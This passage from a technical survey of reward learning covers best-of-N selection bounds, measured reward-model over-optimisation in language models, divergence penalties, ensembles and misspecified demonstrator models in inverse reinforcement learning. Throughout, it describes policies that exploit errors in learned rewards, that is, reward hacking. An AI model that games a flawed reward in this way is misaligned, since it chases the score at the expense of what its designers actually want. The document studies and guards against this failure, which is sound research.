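| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 1.84 | 0.14 |
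| 64 | 32.3 | 3.17 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 128.3 | 4.55 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 500.3 | 5.91 | 1.12 |

At N = 1,000 the bound is vacuous, because no error can exceed 1. It becomes vacuous at about N = 800.

Errors almost this large are possible. Suppose 15 answers in 16 deserve a score of 0.5 and get it, while one in 16 deserves 0.3 but scores just above 0.5. The RMS error is 0.05. The highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers is an overrated one 64% of the time, so the value error is 0.13, close to the limit of 0.14. The selected answers deserve 0.37 on average, compared with 0.49 for an answer picked at random. With larger N, making the overrated answers rarer and their errors bigger gives a value error of at least 0.63ε√N, compared with a bound of about 0.71ε√N. This construction works until the individual errors reach 1, which happens at N = 400 when ε is 0.05.

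Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a similar result for policy loss. In some cases, best-of-N loses at least on the order of ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with a good policy, even though the original model covers that policy well. Their upper bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, and another that grows as ε√N. Choosing N to balance these terms requires knowing ε and how well the model covers good answers, and gives a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), or about 0.14 for ε = 0.05 if we ignore constants. The best possible method has a loss proportional to ε.

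### Are real errors this harmful?

These are worst cases, and real reward errors might be much less damaging. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. This reward ranks all the answers correctly, so best-of-N does no harm at any N. The inequality would still allow a large error, because it uses only the average size of the errors, not which answers they affect.

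Random errors are more harmful, because selection favours answers that the reward happens to overrate. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors then account for a tenth of the variance in the scores and, on average, a tenth of the top-scoring answer's lead over a typical answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives a value error of 0.028 and raises the true reward by 0.25. With 1,000 answers, the value error is 0.051 and the true reward rises by 0.46. As the number of answers increases, the overestimate grows much more slowly than the bound, and the chosen answers keep improving.

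Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, also analyse normally distributed errors and find that best-of-N's average overestimate keeps growing with N. Their alternative method adds random noise to each score before selecting the highest, and its overestimate levels off at the variance of the errors divided by the scale of the noise. They designed the noise to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, but it also makes selection less sensitive to errors in the scores.

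The outcome depends on whether the highest scores come mostly from true quality or from error. In the normal example, they come mostly from quality. If large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality, they come mostly from error, and strong selection can lower the true reward. Data from the original model provides little evidence of which is the case, because the best of 1,000 answers usually comes from the top few thousandths, and a set of 10,000 judged answers contains only about ten from the top 0.1%. The objection is right that the bound is a poor forecast of the actual error, but the designers can't certify a smaller error without evidence about how the reward behaves on its top-scoring outputs.

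### Measurements of over-optimisation

The best-known evidence that true reward can fall comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its judgements, and then optimised against those. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

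Huang and colleagues measured the decline on tasks with correct answers. They drew up to 8,192 solutions to school mathematics problems from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and found that the effect of picking the highest-scoring solution depended on the reward model. Picking from 8,192 solutions with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, but doing so with three larger reward models raised accuracy by 4% to 13%.

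Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and they trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each trained model, they found the N, up to 8,192, at which the selected answers had the highest gold reward. The gain at this peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve proportional to √M. (A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two.)

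Their theory offers a reason for such slow growth. If rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation s, no method can gain more than

s√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and no limit on K, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by a factor of only 1.8. Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. The experiment located each peak with the gold reward, which developers don't have in practice.

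*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies training that changes the language model itself, using a creative writing task. Smaller models judged pairs of stories, and a policy learned from their judgments while a gold model with 32 billion parameters rated the policy. One judge, with 4 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning before each judgment. The policy that learned from it peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. A policy that learned from an untrained version of the same judge ended at 542. In one series with judges of this kind, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320.

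Accuracy on a fixed set of story pairs did not predict which judge would train the better policy. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peak in seven of eight comparisons. An early version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. This is what we would expect if errors on unusual, high-scoring stories matter more than average accuracy. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same model family. When another judge compared stories from the two groups of policies, it preferred the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

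### Penalties on divergence

The standard remedy is to maximise the learned reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a limit on χ². KL divergence is the average of ln w under the new policy, whereas 1 + χ² is the average of w, so rare outputs with huge weights add far less to KL divergence than to χ². Suppose the learned reward gives 1 to one response in a million that should get 0, and correctly gives 0 to all the others. Its RMS error is 0.001. A policy that gives the misscored response half the time has a KL divergence of 6.2, close to the 5.9 for best-of-1,000. But its value error is 0.5, whereas best-of-1,000 with the same RMS error has a value error of at most 0.022.

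The policy reaches this point abruptly as λ falls. It gives the overrated response 2.2% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 99.8% at λ = 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the general formula for the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. The formula depends on the reward error e through exp(e/λ), so reducing the penalty magnifies errors exponentially.

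A strong penalty also prevents real improvement. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with five penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 0.002. The peak gold rating rose from 357 with the strongest penalty to 1,122 with the weakest. In that range, policies gained more from the freedom to improve than they lost by exploiting any additional errors in the learned reward. Penalties below 0.002 were not tested, so the pattern may not continue there.

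Huang and colleagues instead penalise the chi-squared divergence, which appears in the value-error bound. A response's weight then grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. With their definition, which halves the divergence, and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the overrated response gets a weight of only 21, so the policy gives it about twice in 100,000 responses. A response that truly deserved the score of 1 would be just as rare.

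They prove that this form of pessimism loses at most on the order of ε√C, where C is the average squared weight of the policy they compare it with. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They cite earlier work showing that in some cases no strength of KL penalty achieves this guarantee. Their algorithm applies the chi-squared penalty when it selects among sampled answers, and the guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows.

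On the mathematics problems where best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, their method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the best of the larger reward models, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, compared with 13.1% for best-of-N, so the method mainly protects against a bad reward model. These results used the best penalty strength for each case, and the theoretically ideal strength depends on ε and C, which developers don't know.

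### Ensembles and correlated proxies

Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap in true reward between the resulting policy and one trained on the true reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√m as the number of models m grows. The proof assumes that the models are independent and that their errors average to zero for every response.

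Models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors, which averaging their predictions can't remove. If ε is 0.05 for each model and half of the squared error is common to all of them, even an infinite ensemble only reduces ε to 0.035, which lowers the bound for best-of-1,000 from 1.12 to 0.79. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover systematic biases.

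Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the assumption about ε with one about correlation. They call the learned reward a proxy and suppose that, on outputs from a reference policy, it has a correlation of ρ with the true reward. Put both rewards on a scale where they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of g, the first part contributes ρg. The worst possible remainder gives

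improvement ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² removes the part of the shift that the proxy explains. Their max-min method trains a policy to maximise the right-hand side, and so maximises the improvement under the worst true reward consistent with ρ.

For best-of-N with normally distributed proxy scores and ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement under the formula is 0.80 standard deviations at N = 8, 0.70 at N = 16 and zero by N = 64. If ρ = 0.4, it is 0.11 at N = 2 and zero by N = 4.

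Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, a gridworld, and a language model. Compared with an earlier method that penalises √χ², the max-min policies did better under the worst-case reward and were competitive under the true one. In the language-model test, a policy trained with an ensemble of reward models earned only slightly more true reward than the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the max-min policy. The worst-case scores used the same ρ as training, which favours a method built to maximise them.

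The true ρ is unknown because the true reward is hidden, and the researchers note that they have no principled way to choose a value for it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the task. The formula also gives no protection in regions the reference policy never visits, since the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The researchers excluded visits to these regions from the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.

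Even measuring the shift is difficult. In complex tasks, the researchers train a neural network to estimate w. With too little training, the estimates were inaccurate and policies still visited situations that the reference policy rarely or never visited. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no situations that the reference policy never visited, which the researchers suspect may be because it missed rare events.

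### Combining the reward error with an off-policy bound

The change-of-measure inequality limits how much the learned reward can overrate a policy, so the designers can subtract that limit from an off-policy lower bound L:

true value ≥ L − ε√(1 + χ²).

Suppose L is 7.4 for the policy of taking the hall on 90% of trips. With an RMS error of 0.3 in the learned returns, the true value is at least 7.4 − 0.605, or about 6.8. With an RMS error of 1, the combined bound is 5.4, which is below the old policy's value of 5.6 and so doesn't guarantee an improvement.

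The designers should learn the reward from one set of trips and compute L from another, because the confidence bound treats the rewards in the log as fixed in advance. If L and the limit on ε each hold with 95% confidence, the combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence, because the two probabilities of failure add up to at most 10%.

Choosing among many trained policies adds relatively little sampling error. When developers test policies on fresh prompts, the sampling-error term in Tang and colleagues' bound is about 50% larger for choosing one of 100 fixed candidates than for a single policy. The reward-shift term, which is not a sampling error, has to cover whichever policy the developers choose.

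For long tasks, the reward-shift term can easily become the larger problem. The earlier behaviour policy, for example, tosses a fair coin at each of 20 steps. If the new policy picks the first action with probability 0.6, √(1 + χ²) is 1.5, but with probability 0.9 it is 141. In the second case, even an RMS error of 0.01 in the learned returns, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the combined bound vacuous. A much longer log would eventually give a good L, but the factor of 141 would remain. The designers could reduce it only by choosing a policy closer to the old one or collecting judgements of what the new policy produces.

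## Demonstrators who make mistakes

Distribution shift affects a bound after the designers have learned a reward, while a wrong model of the demonstrator affects the learning itself, because it makes the designers infer a different reward from the same choices. How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes.

### Four kinds of error

In the hospital, the hall is worth 8 and the lounge 5. A nurse who makes random slips chooses between the routes by coin toss on 20% of trips and takes the better one otherwise. This nurse ends up in the lounge on 10% of trips, however much worse the lounge is than the hall. A Boltzmann-rational nurse also errs at random, but makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward.

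Under the weaker assumption of bounded suboptimality, the nurse loses at most some amount on average, such as 0.3 per trip, and the mistakes can have any cause. Finally, a nurse with a systematic bias keeps erring in the same direction. For example, a nurse who trained before the hall opened might still take the lounge on nine trips in ten out of habit.

The table compares the four when the hall is better by 3, the true gap, and when it is better by 30. The last column gives the gap that a Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers from unlimited data.

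| Kind of error | Lounge trips if the hall is better by 3 | Lounge trips if the hall is better by 30 | Inferred gap in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips on 20% of trips | 10% | 10% | Hall better by 2.2 in both |
| Boltzmann noise, β = 1 | 4.7% | About one in 10 trillion | Hall better by 3 and by 30 |
| Average loss of at most 0.3 | At most 10% | At most 1% | Hall better by at least 2.2 and at least 4.6 |
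| Habit | 90% | 90% | Lounge better by 2.2 in both |

Random slips leave the direction of the preference intact but hide its strength. A habit can reverse the direction.

### Random slips and the confidence setting

Brown and Niekum tested their Bayesian bound on demonstrators who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20%, again in 200 random grid worlds. When the confidence parameter c was above 1 and no more than 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case feature bound. At c = 50, the bound often fell below the true loss.

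This happens because of the likelihood. At c = 50, an action worth 0.5 less than the best one is about 70 billion times less likely to be chosen. A demonstrator who slips on one step in five will soon take such an action anyway. The posterior then favours rewards under which the slip was almost as good as the best action, and under those rewards a policy that makes the same mistake has almost no loss. At c = 10, the same action is only about 150 times less likely, so the rest of the demonstration can outweigh it.

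A lower c is safer but gives a looser bound. The right value is also hard to guess. Brown and Niekum note that earlier work used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, and the value that failed here is within that range. They mention a method for estimating c from many demonstrations of differing quality, but leave open how to choose it from a few of similar quality.

### A habit that more data cannot correct

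Suppose the designers watch the nurse with the lounge habit, who takes the lounge on 900 of 1,000 trips. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the lounge's favour. Its standard error is 1/√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.105, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 2.4. With 100,000 trips at the same rate, the interval shrinks to 2.18 to 2.22. Both intervals exclude the lounge's true advantage, which is −3.

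A robot trained on this reward always takes the lounge. Almost all of the posterior probability is on rewards under which the lounge is better, so the 0.95-VaR of the robot's policy is 0, although its true loss is 3.

Credible intervals can be too narrow when the model is wrong. In *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, Syring and Martin (2018) give the example of an analyst who estimates the mean of normally distributed data but assumes the wrong standard deviation. If the assumed value is half the true one, a nominal 95% interval contains the mean only 67% of the time. They correct this by raising the likelihood to a power ω, which widens the posterior when ω is below 1. To choose ω, they resample the data many times and adjust ω until about 95% of the resulting intervals contain the estimate from the original data. In this example, the right value of ω is ¼.

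The remedy would help with a nurse who picks a route at the start of each 50-trip shift and keeps to it. Her 1,000 trips contain only 20 decisions, so the 95% interval should run from about 0.7 to 3.7. Setting ω to 1/50 corrects the width. Splitting a ranking into pairs can cause the same problem. The 66 pairs that Brown and colleagues formed from 12 ranked Atari demonstrations are not 66 independent judgements, so a likelihood that treats them as independent will tend to be overconfident.

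But rescaling does not move the centre of the interval, and Syring and Martin require the posterior to concentrate around the right value already. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn, 2023) constructs a different posterior whose intervals have the right coverage in large samples without any tuning. However, these intervals cover the parameter that best fits the data, which for the nurse with the lounge habit is an advantage of 2.2 for the lounge.

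If the trips are independent, the original interval already covers this value at its stated rate. A goodness-of-fit check would not reveal a problem either, because the model has one free parameter and can match any frequency of lounge trips exactly.

### Measuring the error in a reward

To say how much misspecification a method tolerates, we need to measure how wrong a reward is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show why Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is a misleading measure. Multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far from the original without changing which policies are better. A tiny reward and its negative are very close, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

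They use a measure called the STARC distance instead, which takes three steps:

1. Consider all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or by changes that preserve each action's expected reward. Take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

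The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards, which are at right angles as vectors, are about 0.71 apart.

For a single choice of route, the first step subtracts the average reward. Suppose the true rewards are 8 for the hall, 7 for the basement tunnel and 5 for the lounge. A learned reward ten times as large has a Euclidean distance of 106 from the true one and a STARC distance of 0. A learned reward that differs only in giving the tunnel 9 has a Euclidean distance of only 2, but maximizing it leads to the wrong route, and its STARC distance is 0.28.

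The STARC distance also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the true value by at most

U × (best true value − worst true value) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound says that a large distance always allows a large loss for some pair of policies. Any other measure with both properties agrees with the STARC distance up to constant factors.

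### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate describe a demonstrator by a behavioural model, a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the one that the demonstrator follows. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- Whenever f explains a policy that g produced, the reward it infers is within ε of the true one.
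- The same is true of policies that f itself produced.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
- The two models are not identical.

In this definition, the learner sees the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, so there is no sampling error. The nurse's habit violates the first condition as badly as possible, because the reward that fits the nurse's policy under the Boltzmann model favours the lounge and is at distance 1 from the true reward.

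They also show that the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to a demonstrator exactly when, for every possible true reward, the demonstrator behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is within ε of the true one. This condition is hard to check, so they ask the simpler question of whether the model is safe if the demonstrator's policy always stays close to the one the model predicts.

Their Theorem 3 shows that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee any bound below 1 on the STARC distance if the policy may be perturbed, however slightly. A behavioural model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy.

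Near-ties are the simplest example. If the hall is worth 8.01 and the lounge 8, a nurse with β = 1 takes the hall on 50.25% of trips. If we swap the two values, the nurse takes it on 49.75%. The two rewards are at the maximum STARC distance from each other, but they change how often the nurse takes the hall by only half a percentage point. Requiring all rewards to have the same Euclidean length doesn't help, because these two already do.

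The theorem is less alarming in absolute terms, because a robot that takes the wrong route here loses only 0.01. The STARC distance is large because it measures loss relative to the difference between the best and the worst policy, which is also 0.01. If the designers know that one route is better by at least 1, a nurse with β = 1 takes the better route on at least 73% of trips, and a small perturbation cannot change which route they infer is better. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward stays in the restricted set. They also stress that the definition is worst-case, since a single badly placed pair of rewards is enough to violate it.

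### Why a wrong temperature can be harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β, which they call the temperature parameter. This seems to contradict Brown and Niekum's experiment, in which setting c to 50 ruined the bound.

The two results rest on different assumptions. Suppose a nurse is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the learner knows the nurse's exact action probabilities but assumes β = 50. The learner infers that the hall is better by 0.06 instead of 3. It shrinks every other gap by the same factor of 50, so it still ranks policies correctly and the STARC distance is 0.

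Brown and Niekum's learner saw a limited number of actions from a demonstrator that made random slips. The absolute values of the learner's weights had to add up to 1, so it could not compensate for the error in c by shrinking the whole reward. It had to distort the relative sizes of the weights instead.

Even with unlimited data, the slips would distort the learned reward. Suppose a nurse picks at random among three routes on 20% of trips and takes the hall, the best route, on the rest. She then takes the hall on 86.7% of all trips and the tunnel and the lounge on 6.7% each. A Boltzmann model fitted to these frequencies gives the tunnel and the lounge equal rewards, whatever the value of β. The learned reward correctly ranks the hall first, but its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.35.

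Even in the ideal case, a correct ranking does not ensure a correct bound. A learner that assumes β = 50 and leaves the scale free would compute a loss of 0.06 for the lounge instead of 3.

### A more favourable analysis

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they start with a negative result of their own. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model of the demonstrator, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to that model in every state and under every reward. The dataset contains the actions this demonstrator was most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

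Hong and colleagues change the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. Under a few extreme rewards, the demonstrator is a billion times more likely than the assumed model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes strong evidence for an extreme reward, and the assumed model does not account for it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the dataset exactly.

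Their positive theorem rules out such spikes. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, as a function of the reward parameters, at a rate of at least some constant k > 0. (They write c, which here already means the confidence setting.) As a route's reward rises, a nurse who satisfies this condition can't first become less likely to take it and then more likely. The theorem also assumes that a single reward fits the data best. Under these conditions,

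expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence,

where the KL divergence compares the demonstrator's real policy with the assumed one under the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

Suppose the only unknown is the gap between the hall and the lounge, which is at most 3 in either direction. A mild habit gives the nurse a constant pull towards the lounge, so the nurse takes the hall on 94% of trips instead of 95.3%. The theorem then limits the error in the gap to about 0.3, and the actual error with unlimited data is 0.25. For the nurse who takes the lounge on 90% of trips, the limit is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible error.

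Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in grid worlds and in a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who overestimate their control over chance events, are too impatient, or are still learning the task. In each case, the error in the reward was small when the assumed policy was close to the real one. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, many of whom crashed because they did not allow for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate the recordings, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce models of increasing accuracy, and found that the more accurate models gave more accurate rewards.

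These tests favour the method because the reward had only one unknown number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad, which left little room for two very different rewards to explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, that the curvature condition is opaque and that Euclidean distance is the wrong measure. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which the curvature condition fails. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

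The two analyses are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters, while Skalse and Abate ask whether the ranking of policies stays the same. An error of 0.25 in the gap does no harm if the hall is better by 3, but it leads to the wrong route if the hall is better by only 0.2.

### Separating a preference from a bias

Behaviour alone isn't enough to learn a demonstrator's habits along with the reward, which would be the obvious way to correct for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed policy whatever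 the reward is.

The nurse with the lounge habit might therefore be a fairly rational person who likes the lounge, someone who acts out of habit and would be better off in the hall, or someone with no preferences at all. Watching the nurse in other buildings does not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this ambiguity with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward consistent with the nurse's behaviour gives it at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

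Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three odd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person has no preferences and just follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and greedily collects it.
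- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and perversely seeks penalties.

A sensible account of the person must also describe particular biases in detail, so it is probably longer than the odd explanations. Even if we set those aside, any account has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner. This reversed account is only a few symbols longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

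The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are longer is argued for but not proved. But it is hard to see how a different measure of simplicity would rule out the mirror image. People agree to some extent about one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. The designers have to get such an assumption from outside the trip log, for example by deciding that a nurse who has complained about the lounge probably dislikes it.

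### Declaring how bad each demonstrator can be

A limit on a demonstrator's loss is a normative assumption of this kind, and it doesn't require a model of how the mistakes arise. In Kim and colleagues' method, the designers declare a limit εₖ for each demonstrator k. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator k loses at most εₖ. Each limit is a linear constraint, so a linear program can search the resulting set.

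To fix the scale, they require rewards to be at least 0 and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. A policy's occupancy is the discounted share of time it spends on each pair. Its value is the sum of occupancy times reward over all pairs, so losses also lie between 0 and 1.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/Z, where Z is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on other pairs, a limit below 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks.

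All of this assumes consistency, meaning that no declared limit excludes the true reward. The nurse's habit shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the hall and 0 for the lounge. The nurse takes the lounge on 90% of trips, so the nurse's value is 0.1 and the loss is 0.9. If the designers trust the nurse and declare a limit of 0.1 on the loss, the method keeps only rewards that give the hall at most 0.56, which excludes the true one. If they declare the accurate limit of 0.9, every possible reward satisfies it, so the nurse's trips rule out no rewards.

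The method does not detect when a limit is too low. The constant reward satisfies every limit, so the set is never empty, even if the demonstrators contradict one another.

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how well the set recovers the right rewards. Let d* be the occupancy of the truly best policy, and let the gap be the largest loss this policy has under any reward still in the set. The first theorem says that, if the limits are consistent,

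gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

for every demonstrator, where d is the demonstrator's occupancy, ε the declared limit and ‖d − d*‖₁ the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. It also holds for any weighted average of demonstrators, with their limits averaged in the same way. For a second nurse who takes the hall on 80% of trips and has an honest limit of 0.2, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The actual gap is 0.25. For the nurse with the lounge habit, the bound is 2.7, which is vacuous.

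The second theorem doesn't require anyone to be close to the best policy. Consider any reward r under which the best policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires another reward r′, under which the best policy is optimal, and a demonstrator k who meet two conditions:

- The best policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r than under r′.
- Under r′, demonstrator k's loss is at most εₖ and at least εₖ − δ.

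If such a pair exists for every r of this kind, the gap is at most δ. Under r, the best policy's loss is more than δ, and its lead over demonstrator k is more than εₖ − δ. Demonstrator k's loss under r is the sum of these two, so it exceeds εₖ and the method has already excluded r.

The second condition makes the limits hard to choose. If the designers set a limit too low, they may exclude the true reward. If they add a wide safety margin, the demonstrator's loss may not come within δ of the limit, and then the theorem does not apply.

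Even demonstrations that include every correct action may not be enough to identify the true reward. Suppose trips pass two junctions equally often, and a correct turn at either earns 0.5. One nurse is always right at the first junction and wrong at the second, and another nurse is the reverse. Each has a loss of 0.25. If the reward paid 0.5 for wrong turns instead, each nurse would still have a loss of 0.25, so accurate limits on their losses can't distinguish the true reward from its opposite.

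A gap of zero doesn't guarantee a good robot either, because the constant reward is still in the set. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators, on average, the largest advantage over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. If the baseline chooses routes at random and the only demonstrator is the nurse with the lounge habit, this rule gives all the reward to the lounge, even with the honest limit. Adding the second nurse isn't enough to correct this, because the two nurses together still use the lounge on 55% of trips. The rule gives the lounge 0.625 and the hall 0.375.

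In the experiments, the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge. The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that moved the agent to another cell. Demonstrators knew where some portals led and ignored the rest. The table gives the loss of the policy that is best under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps. The comparison method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes noise much like the Boltzmann model's.

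| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first case, the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. The second case is more impressive, because no demonstrator knows more than one portal. The researchers used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so the method can work without a separate limit for each.

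The other experiment trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. The model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because it learned to reward the common mistakes.

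In both experiments, the demonstrators could fill gaps in one another's knowledge. Neither experiment covers the case where all the nurses trained before the hall opened and so share the same habit. Designers also usually don't know the right limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data. That can work if the validation data contain independent evidence about the true reward, but more trips by the same nurses would only show the same habit again.

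### Wrong labels in comparisons

The same distinction between random and systematic error applies when people compare trips instead of demonstrating them. Suppose a nurse judges according to the Bradley–Terry model, but a faulty form flips each answer with probability ρ. If one trip is better by g, the recorded answer favours it with probability

(1 − ρ)σ(g) + ρσ(−g).

With ρ = 0.1 and a true gap of 3, 86.2% of answers favour the better trip, compared with 95.3% without flips. Fitting a model that leaves out the flips gives an estimated gap of 1.83. For a true gap of 1, the estimate is 0.78. However large the true gap is, the estimate can't exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.2, because at least one answer in ten favours the worse trip.

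With enough answers, flips at a rate below one half never reverse the preference between two trips. They can still reverse the choice between two policies, because they shrink large gaps in reward more than small ones. Suppose nine in ten trips by a shortcut are better than an ordinary trip by 1, but on the tenth the robot hits a patient, which is worse by 20. The shortcut is then worse by 1.1 on average. If the nurse compares each kind of trip with an ordinary one and 10% of the answers are flipped, the model learns gaps of 0.78 and 2.2, so the shortcut is better by 0.48 on average under the learned reward.

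If the designers know ρ, they can put the formula above into the likelihood and recover the true gaps. At a gap of 3 with one answer in ten flipped, they need about four times as many comparisons as they would with no flips to get the same precision. But they cannot estimate ρ from answers about a single pair, because a trip that wins 86.2% of the time might be better by 1.83 with no flips or by 3 with one flip in ten. They can estimate it from pairs whose right answer is beyond doubt, such as a collision compared with an ordinary trip, since almost every answer that favours the collision must be an error.

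This check does not detect a systematic bias. A nurse who favours the lounge because it is familiar will still judge collisions correctly. The pessimistic method that Zhu and colleagues analysed does not protect against this bias either, because it only guards against pairs with few comparisons. As the biased answers accumulate, the lounge's lower bound rises towards its inflated estimate, and the robot chooses the lounge.

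## Environments that differ from the model or change

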